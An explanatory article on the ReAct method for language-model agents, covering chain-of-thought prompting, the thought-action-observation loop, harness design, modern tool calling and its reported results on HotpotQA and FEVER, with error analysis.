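# ReAct: alternating reasoning and action in language-model agents, from question answering to robots and drones

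## The ideas ReAct combines

ReAct is a method for running a language model as an agent, a system that carries out a task by taking actions and reading their results. The model writes a short piece of reasoning, takes an action such as a web search, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it finishes the task. The name combines "reasoning" and "acting". ReAct's inventors tested it on question answering, fact checking, a text game set in a household and a simulated shopping site. Other researchers have since applied the same loop to robot arms, mobile robots, humanoids and drones.

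By early 2022, before ReAct, researchers had language models that reasoned in writing and, separately, language models that issued commands. ReAct alternates between reasoning and issuing commands, and is best understood as a way to correct the faults of both approaches.

### Language models and few-shot prompting

A language model predicts text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next token, which may be only a piece of a word). Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, a paper on household robots, write the probability of a whole text as a product in which each word depends on all the words before it:

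$$p(w_0, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{j=0}^{n} p(w_j \mid w_0, \dots, w_{j-1})$$

A language model does every task, from translating a sentence to ordering a web search, by continuing a text. Whatever is already in that text, true or false, affects what comes next. The text available to the model at each step is its context, which consists of the instructions, any examples, and the record so far.

Until about 2020, the usual way to adapt a model to a particular task was fine-tuning, which means further training on thousands of labelled examples, often many more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a large enough model can often perform a task without fine-tuning. Its model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. If the context contains a few English sentences with their French translations, followed by an English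 sentence alone, the model continues in French. This is called few-shot prompting, and it doesn't change the parameters. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted in GPT-3's context of 2,048 tokens. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many.

Why this works is less clear. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task on the spot or recognises a pattern from its training. A later textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), leans towards recognition and describes the examples as a way to activate knowledge the model already has.

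### Agents, actions and observations

Engineers turn a language model into an agent by adding software, called the harness, that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. This lets the model look things up or press buttons, which it can't do by only continuing text. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the arrangement in general terms: at each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action based on its context, and receives the next observation. An action is a command that the harness carries out, such as a search, a button press or a robot movement. An observation is whatever comes back, as text or images.

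OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) is a good early example. It gave a version of GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model read the question and the text of the current page, then had to reply with one command from a short list, such as running a search, following a link, scrolling, quoting a passage, or stopping to answer. The harness ignored any other text but still counted it as a step. Every step began with a fresh context, so the model's only memory of what it had done was a written summary from the harness.

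Engineers call this kind of arrangement a closed loop, in which each step depends on the observed result of the previous one. An open loop follows a plan written in full beforehand, without checking the result of each step.

### Reasoning with no contact with the world

Ordinary few-shot examples pair a question with only its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds the reasoning steps between them. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The example states that two cans of three make six and that five and six make eleven before giving the answer. A model that is given a few such examples writes out its own steps for the next question. One question describes a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when given ordinary examples, but when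 given worked examples it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, with no actions in between. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level math word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 model and of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Models well below about 100 billion parameters did not benefit, because the reasoning they wrote was fluent but made no sense.

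In tests by Wei and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompting helped only when the model wrote meaningful working before its answer. To check whether extra computation alone explained the benefit, they had the model write a row of dots in place of the working, and the benefit vanished. It also vanished when the working came after the answer. This is roughly what one would expect of a system that predicts each word from the words before it. The effect was also less sensitive to changes in the examples than few-shot prompting often is. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering the examples moved GPT-3's accuracy on one task from near chance (54.3%) to 93.4%, whereas chains of thought by three different writers all beat ordinary prompting by a wide margin.

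Chain-of-thought reasoning is less reliable when a question needs facts from outside the prompt. Wei and colleagues checked 50 chains that reached the right answer on GSM8K and found 48 of them sound, but GSM8K's word problems state every fact needed to solve them. Yao and colleagues give an example in which PaLM had to check the claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. Its chain of thought stated that the film was made in 2010 and concluded that the claim was correct. A single Wikipedia search would have shown that the film dates from 2007.

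In a longer chain, the model reasons from the false date as it would from a true one, and it receives no outside information that could contradict it, so the mistake spreads to later steps. Yao and colleagues call the invented fact a "hallucination" and its spread "error propagation".

### Acting without keeping track

Meanwhile, other researchers were using language models to choose actions. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 and Codex, two OpenAI models, the name of a household chore and one worked example. The models expanded "make breakfast" into steps such as "open fridge" and "grab milk". The plans read well, but a simulated household could execute only 18% of them. Some named objects that the simulator did not recognise, and others skipped a necessary step, such as opening the fridge before taking the milk out. Huang and colleagues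 then matched each step to the nearest permitted action before the model wrote the next one, which raised the figure to 79%, though human judges found the resulting plans somewhat less correct. The method was still open-loop, meaning that the model received no feedback on the results of its steps.

WebGPT and some robot systems of 2022 received information from their environments. SayCan weighed a language model's suggestions against a robot's chances of carrying them out. Inner Monologue went further by feeding success reports and scene descriptions back into the model's context, according to *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Yao and colleagues name Inner Monologue as the closest forerunner of ReAct.

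Systems of this type mostly lacked a step for reasoning. Yao and Cao (2022), in a blog post also titled *ReAct*, complain that they turned a description of the situation straight into a command, without reasoning about larger goals or keeping a working memory. A transcript in the ReAct paper illustrates the problem with an Act-only agent, the comparison method in which the model takes actions but writes no reasoning. The task, in a text game, was to put a clean knife on a countertop. The agent found a knife, picked it up, walked to a different countertop and gave the command to clean the knife in the sink. It was not at the sink, so the game reported that nothing happened. The agent then went to a third countertop, tried and failed to take another knife, went back for the first one (which it was already holding), and began the same steps again, without ever going to the sink.

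The agent's context included everything it needed, including that it had the knife and had not visited the sink, but the model had to choose the right command directly from that long record. When Yao and colleagues let the same model write reasoning between its actions, it noted after picking up the knife that it next had to go to the sink and clean the knife, and it did so. They call such a note a thought. The model writes it for itself, and it changes the model's context but nothing in the outside world. A transcript that the inventors picked can show what failure without thoughts looks like, but not how common it is. To find that out, researchers measure the success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent completes the whole task. The run without thoughts counts as a failure, even though the agent found the right object.

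Cooking, an example Yao and colleagues also use, shows why a person needs both reasoning and action. A cook who only reasons might write a soup recipe at a desk and include salt because kitchens usually have it. If this kitchen has none, every later step about seasoning is wrong, and the cook never finds out. A cook who only acts opens the cupboard and sees that there is no salt, but doesn't keep track of what the salt was for or how far along the soup is, and so may keep searching cupboards while the pot boils over. A cook who does both sees that the salt is missing, changes the recipe to use soy sauce, and uses the recipe as a reminder to stop searching and turn down the heat.

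### How a robot is controlled

A web browser can carry out a command directly, but a robot needs a system to turn "pick up the cup" into movement. Engineers usually divide that work into layers.

The top layer is a planner, which takes the overall task and the current view of the scene and outputs the next subtask. A lower layer turns that subtask into movements. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes the division this way. Often the planner picks from a list of skills, which are ready-made abilities it can call by name. The kitchen robot of Ahn and colleagues had skills such as "pick up the sponge" and "go to the table". The list matters because a language model has no information about what a given robot can do. It may recommend a vacuum cleaner for a spilled drink even if the room doesn't contain one or the robot can't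 use it.

Below the planner, a low-level controller turns the skill, or a target position, into motor commands many times a second. In Ahn and colleagues' robot, a running skill repeatedly specified the hand's target position and angle, whether to open or close the gripper, and how to move the wheeled base. There may be more layers below this, as *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) describes motion commands that go to other controllers for execution.

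Both levels receive sensor feedback, but at different speeds. The controller uses readings from the joints and cameras to correct a movement while it is happening. The planner needs only occasional updates, such as when the robot has the cup or has dropped it. A robot therefore runs a fast closed loop inside a slow one, and a language model that writes out its reasoning belongs in the slow one. The split also makes experiments easier. According to the survey *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), many researchers design only the planner and use an existing movement layer.

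Two kinds of model recur in this work. A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input, so it can plan directly from images of the scene. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a vision-language-action model as a system that takes images and a language instruction and directly generates control commands. The definition explicitly excludes systems that choose from a list of skills. Developers generally make a vision-language-action model by fine-tuning a vision-language model on recordings of robots doing tasks. One well-known example, π0, generates up to 50 actions a second, producing them in batches to keep its motion smooth.

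Many recent systems use both. A vision-language model drafts a plan, perhaps as a series of positions for the arm to pass through, and an execution stage converts it into continuous movement. The robot then looks again and replans. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) points out that nothing in the execution stage's training forces it to follow the plan, because it can usually see the images and the instruction too. A sensible written plan is therefore weak evidence about why the arm moved as it did.

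### The origin of ReAct

Yao and colleagues at Princeton University and Google Brain introduced ReAct in October 2022, prompting the language model PaLM with a handful of examples. They claimed that a language model solves tasks better when it mixes thoughts with actions than when it only reasons or only acts. Thoughts let the model make, track and change a plan, and actions bring in outside facts that it can use in its next thought.

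## How to build a ReAct loop

A ReAct agent consists of a language model, a prompt, a set of actions and a harness. Many earlier agents had the same parts. ReAct added the option for the model to write a thought at each step.

### The formal definition

Yao and colleagues start from an agent without thoughts. At step $t$ it receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$ from a set $A$ of permitted actions, following a policy:

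$$\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$$

The policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The bar means "given", and $c_t$ is the context, the record of the run so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

In the household game, $o_1$ is the description of the room and the task, $a_1$ might be "go to countertop 1", and $o_2$ lists what is on that countertop. The formula leaves out the instructions and worked examples, which come before the record and stay the same throughout a run.

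This agent has to get from $c_t$ to a command in one jump, which is where the Act-only agent in the knife task failed. ReAct gives the model room to work out the steps in between by enlarging the set of actions:

$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

Here $L$ is the set of all possible pieces of language, and $\cup$ joins the two sets. At each step the agent can now either take an ordinary action or write some text, which is a thought. The environment does not respond to a thought, so the context grows only by the thought itself. After an ordinary action it grows by the action and the new observation:

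$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t) \quad \text{after a thought } \hat{a}_t$$

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_{t+1}) \quad \text{after an action } a_t$$

In a thought, the model writes a plain sentence into the context, stating something it would otherwise have to infer from the record or recall from its training. Later steps can use that sentence, but it adds no new information from outside.

The larger set is harder to learn by trial and error. A game accepts a limited number of commands, but $L$ is unlimited and most of it is useless, so an agent starting from nothing would rarely find a helpful thought. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by prompting PaLM, which already gives sensible sentences a high probability.

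### The loop as a program

The definition translates almost directly into code:

```
context = instructions + examples + task
repeat up to the step limit:
    output = model(context)
    if output is a thought:
        context = context + output
    else:
        observation = run(output)
        context = context + output + observation
        if the task is over: return the result
return failure
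```

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends it the whole context every time.

Yao (2023) published a working version for GPT-3 in *ReAct Prompting*. Its question-answering loop takes about thirty lines and has the model generate a thought and an action together. The harness appends "Thought 1:" to the context, then stops the model when it is about to write "Observation 1:".

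Generation must stop there because every example in the prompt has an observation after each action. If the model continued, it would probably write the observation itself, and its next thought would build on an invented Wikipedia passage. Instead, the harness runs the real search and inserts the result.

The harness then separates the thought from the action by looking for the label "Action 1:". If the model left the label out, the harness keeps the first line as the thought, adds the label and calls the model again for the action alone. It also repeats a Wikipedia request up to ten times if the connection times out.

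### Choosing the actions

For question answering and fact checking, Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions:

- `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name. If there is no such page, it returns the names of five similar ones.
- `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the find command in a web browser.
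- `finish[answer]` submits an answer and ends the run.

Yao and colleagues made these tools weak on purpose, to imitate a person using Wikipedia and to make the model work out in writing what to look for. `search` mostly needs the exact name of a page, while better search systems of the time could find a passage from a loosely worded query. A weak tool makes sense in an experiment about reasoning, but someone who mainly wants correct answers would do better with a stronger one. A search that returns nothing useful uses up a step, and Yao and colleagues found that the model had trouble recovering afterward.

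The actions depend on the task. In the household game, the model can, for example, go to a place, open a container, or take an object. On the shopping site, it can search, choose a product and options such as colour, and buy. On a robot, the actions would be skills.

A longer list of functions lets an agent do more, but it also gives the model more ways to choose badly. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a current guide for developers, suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft limit. It also recommends merging functions that always run one after the other and having the program supply values it already has, such as an order number, instead of asking the model for them. The guide also advises making invalid commands impossible to express. For example, a light switch function with separate "on" and "off" settings is a bad design because the model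 could set both to true.

### Writing the examples

Each example in a ReAct prompt is a full record of the thoughts, actions and observations in one solved task. Yao and colleagues took six questions at random from HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. For fact checking, they took three claims from FEVER, where the agent must judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information to decide. They wrote the solutions by hand. Adding more examples did not improve the results.

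The annotators wrote the examples by solving each task and typing their thoughts as they went, which took no special technique. The examples show the model both the format and what thoughts are for. To answer whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first, one example uses thoughts to pick out the two dates and compare them (1844 < 1989). In another, a search for "Adam Clayton Powell" finds no page and returns a list of similar names, and the next thought is used to choose the film from that list. Including a failed search like this one is probably worthwhile, because a model that has seen only successful searches has no example to follow when one fails.

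For ALFWorld, the household game, Yao and colleagues wrote three examples for each of six types of task, such as cleaning or heating an object, and put two in each prompt. The harness checks the task's type and loads examples of the same type. This gives the model a close pattern to follow, but someone has to write examples for every type of task, and later critics have asked how much of the agent's success comes from the similarity between the examples and the task.

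Examples also take up room in the context on every call. Yao and colleagues warn that complex tasks with many possible actions may need more examples than fit. Fine-tuning avoids this limit but needs far more data. They had the large PaLM model generate 3,000 runs that ended in correct answers, then fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on those runs.

### Dense and sparse thoughts

In the question-answering prompts, a thought comes before every action. Yao and colleagues call these dense thoughts. They suit short runs in which each result changes what the agent should look up next. A program can process them easily because every step has the same layout. They also prevent the model from skipping the reasoning at a step that needs it.

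For the game and the shopping site, the examples contain thoughts only at important points, and the model chooses when to write one. Sparse thoughts suit long runs in which many actions are routine. In one of the ALFWorld examples in Yao's code, the agent must find an apple and put it on a side table. In its first thought, the agent lists the places where an apple is likely to be and plans to check them one by one, starting with the fridge. It then takes ten actions without writing another thought, trying the fridge, three dining tables, the side table, the countertop and the sink before it finds an apple in the garbage can and picks it up. It then writes a second thought, noting that it has the apple and must now take it to the side table.

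With dense thoughts, the agent would have noted at each stop that there was no apple and that it should try the next place. These notes would have lengthened the context without changing any decision. Sparse thoughts keep the record shorter and each call cheaper, but they depend on the model producing a thought when one is needed.

The harness has to distinguish thoughts from commands. In Yao's ALFWorld code, any line that begins with "think:" counts as a thought, and the harness replies "OK." By the formal definition, a thought produces no observation, so this reply only maintains the pattern of a command followed by a reply.

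### Limiting and ending a run

A run can end when the model outputs a finishing action, such as `finish[answer]`, or when the environment detects success, as ALFWorld does when the object is in the right place. Detection by the environment is more reliable because the model can't declare a task complete by mistake, but it only works where software can check the result. The Wikipedia environment can't check whether an answer is right, so the question-answering agent has to decide when it has enough information to answer.

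Some runs would never end by either route. Yao and colleagues describe a common error in which the model keeps repeating the same thought and action. They suspect the cause is greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next token, so no random variation breaks the repetition.

A step limit keeps a run from continuing indefinitely. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER because they found that more steps did not help. ALFWorld needs a much higher limit. Yao's code allows 49 steps, counting each thought as one, and even this is tight because the longest tasks can take an expert program more than 50.

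The builder must also decide what happens when a run reaches its step limit. Yao's question-answering code submits an empty answer, which counts as wrong. The paper also tries falling back on chain-of-thought reasoning, where the model writes 21 chains and the harness takes the most common answer. That answer comes from the model's memory and may be wrong, but unlike an empty answer, it could be right. The model can also write the chains first, with the harness starting a ReAct run only if no answer appears in at least half of them. This saves searching when the model's answers agree, but risks accepting a mistake that the chains share.

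### A worked example

One of the six HotpotQA examples is a question about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. The table shows the whole run, with the thoughts and observations shortened.

| Step | Thought | What the thought does | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the Colorado orogeny, find the area its eastern sector extends into, then find that area's elevation range. | Splits the question into parts | `search[Colorado orogeny]` | It was an episode of mountain building in Colorado and surrounding areas. |
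| 2 | This doesn't mention the eastern sector, so look that up. | Notices what is missing | `lookup[eastern sector]` | The eastern sector extends into the High Plains. |
| 3 | The area is the High Plains, so search for its elevation range. | Extracts a fact and sets the next goal | `search[High Plains]` | The name refers to one of two distinct regions. |
| 4 | Search for High Plains (United States) instead. | Rewords the search | `search[High Plains (United States)]` | From east to west, the land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet. |
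| 5 | The High Plains rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet, so that is the answer. | Draws the conclusion | `finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` | (The run ends.) |

A person wrote these thoughts as an example for the model to follow, so the run shows how the method is meant to work but is not evidence of how well it works.

The first thought contains a plan to find "the area" and then its elevation, without naming the area because its name is still unknown. The High Plains first appear in the second observation, and the third thought adds the name to the plan. An open-loop plan could not have included the search for the High Plains unless the planner already knew the answer to that part of the question.

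The fourth thought depends on knowledge from outside the record, because the observation before it, as printed in the example, doesn't name either of the two regions. The writer presumably chose the one in the United States because Colorado is there, and the model has to make similar inferences.

Yao and colleagues made the prompts for their comparison methods by deleting parts of the same examples. Deleting the thoughts from this example leaves an Act-only prompt with the same five actions but no explanation of why the second search for the High Plains differs from the first. Deleting the actions and observations instead leaves a chain of thought, which includes the High Plains' elevation and the fact that the eastern sector extends into them, but not where either fact came from.

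### Repairing a run by editing thoughts

Because thoughts are ordinary text in the context, a person can edit them during a run. Yao and colleagues demonstrated this on an ALFWorld task that involved fetching a keychain. The run failed after the model wrote a false statement in its thought at step 17. When a person deleted that statement and added hints to the thought at step 23, the agent finished the task.

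In the formal definition's terms, the person changed the context $c_t$ but not the policy $\pi$. Every later action depends on the context, so removing one false sentence can affect all of them. An Act-only run has no such sentence to remove. A person could replace a bad action, but the model would choose the next one from a record that still contains no plan, and it might well return to what it was doing before. Otherwise, the person would have to type the correct actions one at a time, perhaps dozens of them. Changing the behaviour of an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) would normally require more training.

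Yao and colleagues demonstrated this only once and left systematic study to future work. The method also needs someone to read the thoughts closely enough to spot the false one, and it works only to the extent that the model's actions follow from its written thoughts.

### Building a loop with current models

Developers today describe each action to the model as a function, with a name, a description, and a list of its inputs in a standard format called JSON Schema. The model replies with a structured tool call, such as a request for `get_weather` with the location "Paris". Because the call arrives separately from ordinary text, developers rarely need to write a parser that searches the model's text for "Action 1:".

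OpenAI describes tool calling in five steps. The application sends the model a request with a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs the matching code, sends the result back in a new request, and receives either a final response or more tool calls. This is the 2022 ReAct loop with two simplifications. The model's output stops at the tool call, so the harness doesn't need to check for the word "Observation". The loop can end when a response contains no tool calls, so it doesn't need a `finish` action.

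A setting called strict mode ensures that each call fits its schema. This prevents malformed commands, which Yao's code had to repair, but the model can still make a valid call that is a bad choice, such as a search for the wrong page.

The model may also make several calls at once, so one piece of reasoning can lead to several actions. This saves time when the calls are independent, such as checking the weather in two cities. It wouldn't help in the Colorado example, because each search depends on the previous result. Developers can switch off parallel calls.

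The laboratories also now train models to reason without examples showing them how, though reasoning between tool calls came later. Anthropic's *Extended thinking with tool use*, an example notebook for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, describes a model that reasoned before its tool requests but not after the results came back. That model could plan a search in writing, but it couldn't then work out what a result meant and what to try next, as in the second, third and fourth thoughts of the Colorado example.

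Newer models can reason about each tool result before acting on it, which Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of its current documentation, calls interleaved thinking. This is automatic on every model with "adaptive thinking", in which the model chooses when to think and how deeply. In ReAct's terms, these are sparse thoughts that don't need examples in the prompt.

OpenAI warns that examples may make reasoning models perform worse, and recommends them mainly for correcting recurring failures. It puts more weight on clear tool descriptions, and suggests checking whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the information the model has. Much of the effort that went into writing example runs in 2022 can now go into those descriptions.

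The model's thoughts have become harder to see. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but the newest models return an empty field by default. The full reasoning is sent encrypted, and the harness must return it unchanged with the tool result. Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar arrangement, and Gemini 3 models reject a tool-calling request if the encrypted reasoning is missing. OpenAI also requires developers to return the model's reasoning items with the tool results. The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue from it, which is also why Yao's harness added each thought to the context.

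Anthropic charges for all the reasoning its models produce, including the parts it doesn't show. On most of its recent models, reasoning from earlier turns also stays in the context and takes up space.

The keychain repair is no longer possible on a service like Anthropic's. If a developer types a corrected thought into one of the empty fields, Anthropic's software ignores it. On several current Anthropic models, changing a message that comes before encrypted reasoning can cause an error. A person can still send the agent a new instruction, but the mistaken thought stays in the record. Someone who needs to edit thoughts can run the 2022 loop on a model with public weights.

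Reusing the old prompt on the newest commercial models may also lead to refusals. Anthropic warns that several of them may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the reply, and a prompt that requires a "Thought:" line before every action comes close to asking for that.

Several of Anthropic's models write something that looks like a ReAct thought, which Anthropic calls a progress update. Before a tool call, the model briefly states what it has just found and what it will do next. In Anthropic's example, the model writes that a program never refreshes an expired login token, and says it is about to edit the file to fix this. The second thought in the apple example has the same form. But the model writes a progress update for the person watching, separately from its reasoning, and the developer sees only a summary of that reasoning. In 2022, a person reading a ReAct thought saw the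 exact text that the model used for its next step.

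## Results on questions that need looking up

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on two sets of questions that a person could answer with Wikipedia. ReAct alone did better than chain-of-thought reasoning on fact checking but worse on question answering. Combining the two methods gave the best scores of any prompting method on both sets.

### HotpotQA and FEVER

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Some ask for a comparison, such as which of two magazines started first. Others, like the Colorado orogeny question, require a chain of lookups, in which one article supplies the name to look up next.

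*F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) describes two versions of the test. In the easier one, a system receives ten articles, two of which contain the necessary facts. In the "full-wiki" version, it has to find the articles itself. Yao and colleagues tested PaLM in a setup resembling the full-wiki version, where it received only the question and had to answer from memory or by using the Wikipedia actions. They scored answers by exact match, which requires the same words as the reference answer, apart from trivial differences such as capital letters.

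*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) tests fact checking with 185,445 claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Their agreement was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so some of the labels are open to dispute.

*A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes two ways to score FEVER. Label accuracy counts only the verdict, while the stricter FEVER score also requires a complete set of evidence for supported and refuted claims. Yao and colleagues reported accuracy, so a correct guess counts even if the search found nothing useful.

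### ReAct against its own parts

All the methods in the comparison used PaLM with 540 billion parameters and the same hand-written examples, with different parts deleted. Standard prompting kept only the questions and answers.

| Method | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Act-only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Standard prompting | 28.7 | 57.1 |

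On HotpotQA, PaLM did slightly worse using ReAct with Wikipedia than using chain-of-thought reasoning without Wikipedia or answering immediately. On FEVER, ReAct beat chain of thought by 4.6 points.

Writing thoughts raised scores on both tests, by 1.7 and 2.0 points over Act-only. For example, one FEVER claim was that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010. Both agents searched for the film's page, which gives the date as 2007. The Act-only agent still accepted the claim, while the ReAct agent wrote in its next thought that the film was made in 2007 and rejected the claim.

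Access to Wikipedia had less consistent effects. Act-only scored 1.8 points higher than standard prompting on FEVER but 3.0 points lower on HotpotQA, probably because FEVER needs less searching. *CFEVER* (2024), a paper on a Chinese version of the test, cites a finding that 87% of FEVER's claims require only one Wikipedia page. Whether a claim is true may depend on a single date, which one successful search can find. A HotpotQA question usually takes at least two searches, and the weak search tool could fail on any of them.

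These differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them. Yao's code page lists PaLM's ReAct scores on 500 random questions from each dataset as 29.4 on HotpotQA and 62.2 on FEVER, while the paper's main table has 27.4 and 60.9. For a score near 28% on 500 questions, the standard error is about two points, as large as ReAct's deficit to chain of thought on HotpotQA, so it is safest to treat the two methods as about equal there. The choice of model also mattered, as GPT-3 with ReAct scored 30.4 on HotpotQA but only 54 on FEVER.

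### Combining memory and search

Chain-of-thought reasoning tended to be well organised but often relied on invented facts. ReAct's facts were more accurate, but it sometimes got stuck. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote two rules for switching between them.

Both rules use a vote among 21 chains of thought, a method called self-consistency. A temperature of 0.7 makes the word choice random enough that the chains differ. The ReAct-first rule holds the vote only if the agent reaches its step limit without an answer. The vote-first rule runs ReAct only if the most common answer appears in fewer than half the chains.

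With 21 chains, $n/2$ is 10.5, so an answer needs 11 votes. One HotpotQA question asks for the first year in which an organisation in the Bronx published a certain scientific journal. Suppose nine chains answer 1916, seven 1909 and five 1912 (invented counts). Under the vote-first rule, nine votes are too few, so the harness starts a ReAct run to look for the date. Under the ReAct-first rule, the harness would take this vote only after a failed search, and would then accept 1916 because that rule sets no minimum.

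The reference answer is 1909, but PaLM's chain of thought gave 1916. If 13 of the 21 chains had made the same mistake, the vote-first rule would have returned 1916 without a search.

| Method | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote alone | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct first, then vote | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote first, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

Both combinations beat the vote alone on both tests, and they matched the 21-chain vote with only three to five chains. On HotpotQA, most of the improvement over plain ReAct came from voting. The vote scored 33.4 without using Wikipedia, and adding ReAct raised this by only 1.7 points. On FEVER, the best combination added 4.2 points. The better order differed between the two tests, so someone with a new task would have to try both.

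### Comparison with trained systems

Yao and colleagues also listed scores for the best supervised systems of the day, which had trained on thousands of labelled examples. These systems scored 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on FEVER, far above anything prompting achieved.

The HotpotQA figure comes from *Adaptive Information Seeking for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021). Its system, AISO, learned to choose among three ways of finding a passage: matching words, matching meaning and following links. Its training used HotpotQA's labels for which passages contain the evidence. AISO read about 36 passages per question, whereas PaLM had six worked examples and at most seven steps. The gap therefore reflects AISO's better search and much more task-specific training, as well as any difference in reasoning.

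The FEVER comparison is misleading because the 89.5, from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), is the score on a simpler version of the task with only two verdicts, supported and refuted. ReAct's prompts also allowed "not enough info". On the three-verdict task, the same retrieval system scored 72.5, and the best system then available scored 76.8. The best ReAct combination was about 12 points below that top score, rather than the 25 points the comparison suggests.

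The same paper also tested BART, a language model that was trained on FEVER and answers from its parameters alone. It scored 64.0 when choosing among three verdicts, almost as high as the best ReAct combination, so a good FEVER score is clearly possible without looking anything up. PaLM's score is still impressive because it had seen only three solved claims.

### Why the runs failed

To find out how the methods differed on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues labelled 200 runs by hand, with 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs chosen at random from each method.

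| Outcome | Label | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Sound reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Correct answer | Invented reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| Wrong answer | Reasoning error, including loops | 47% | 16% |
| Wrong answer | Useless search result | 23% | – |
| Wrong answer | Invented reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Wrong answer | Right answer in different words | 29% | 28% |

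In this table, invented facts account for 56% of chain of thought's failed runs and 0% of ReAct's. Summaries often misread these figures as rates of hallucination across all runs.

Weighting each share by how often the method was right or wrong gives a rough overall rate. Chain of thought was right 29.4% of the time, so invented material appeared in about $0.14 \times 29.4 + 0.56 \times 70.6 \approx 44\%$ of its runs. For ReAct, the same calculation gives $0.06 \times 27.4 + 0 \times 72.6 \approx 2\%$. The difference is still large, though it rests on small samples.

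ReAct's 0% for invented facts also depends on how failed runs were labelled. The shares add up to about 100%, which suggests that each run received only one label. A run that invented a fact and then got stuck in a loop might count only as a reasoning error.

ReAct could invent facts. One question was whether the board game *San Marco* or *About Time* came out first. A search for "San Marco" returned a district of Venice, and a search for "About Time" found nothing. The model then wrote that *About Time* was a 2013 film and answered that *San Marco* came first. The answer was correct, but nothing in the search results supported it.

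Reasoning errors were ReAct's most common problem. In many cases the model got stuck in a loop, and in others it began with a bad plan. One question listed nine actors from the musical *Hairspray* and asked for the middle name of an actress who appeared with them. The model planned to search for the actors one at a time, but it would have run out of its seven steps before finishing the list. Yao and colleagues suggest that the fixed pattern of thought, action and observation makes the reasoning less flexible. With chain-of-thought prompting, the mistakes were simpler. In one run the model gave the birth years of two basketball players as 1987 and 1961 and concluded that the one born in 1987 was older.

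Searches that returned nothing useful caused another 23% of ReAct's failures. For example, a search for "goddess frigg" found no page because the page is titled "Frigg". A stronger search tool should prevent many of these failures.

More than a quarter of the answers marked wrong for each method were correct but worded differently from the reference answer. For example, one chain of thought produced "Psych", the name of a television series, but the reference answer was "Psych is an American detective comedy-drama". If these shares held for all the answers marked wrong, the true accuracy of both methods would be nearly 50%. Some reference answers were also out of date. One hotel had grown since Yang and colleagues collected the questions, so ReAct's answer, the hotel's current size, failed the exact-match test.

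### Fine-tuning on successful runs

Six examples in a prompt may not be enough to teach a model both reasoning and searching. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller PaLM models, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, on 3,000 successful ReAct runs. They did the same for the other three methods.

With prompting alone, ReAct was the worst of the four methods on the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter models, but after fine-tuning it was the best. The 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on ReAct runs beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter model.

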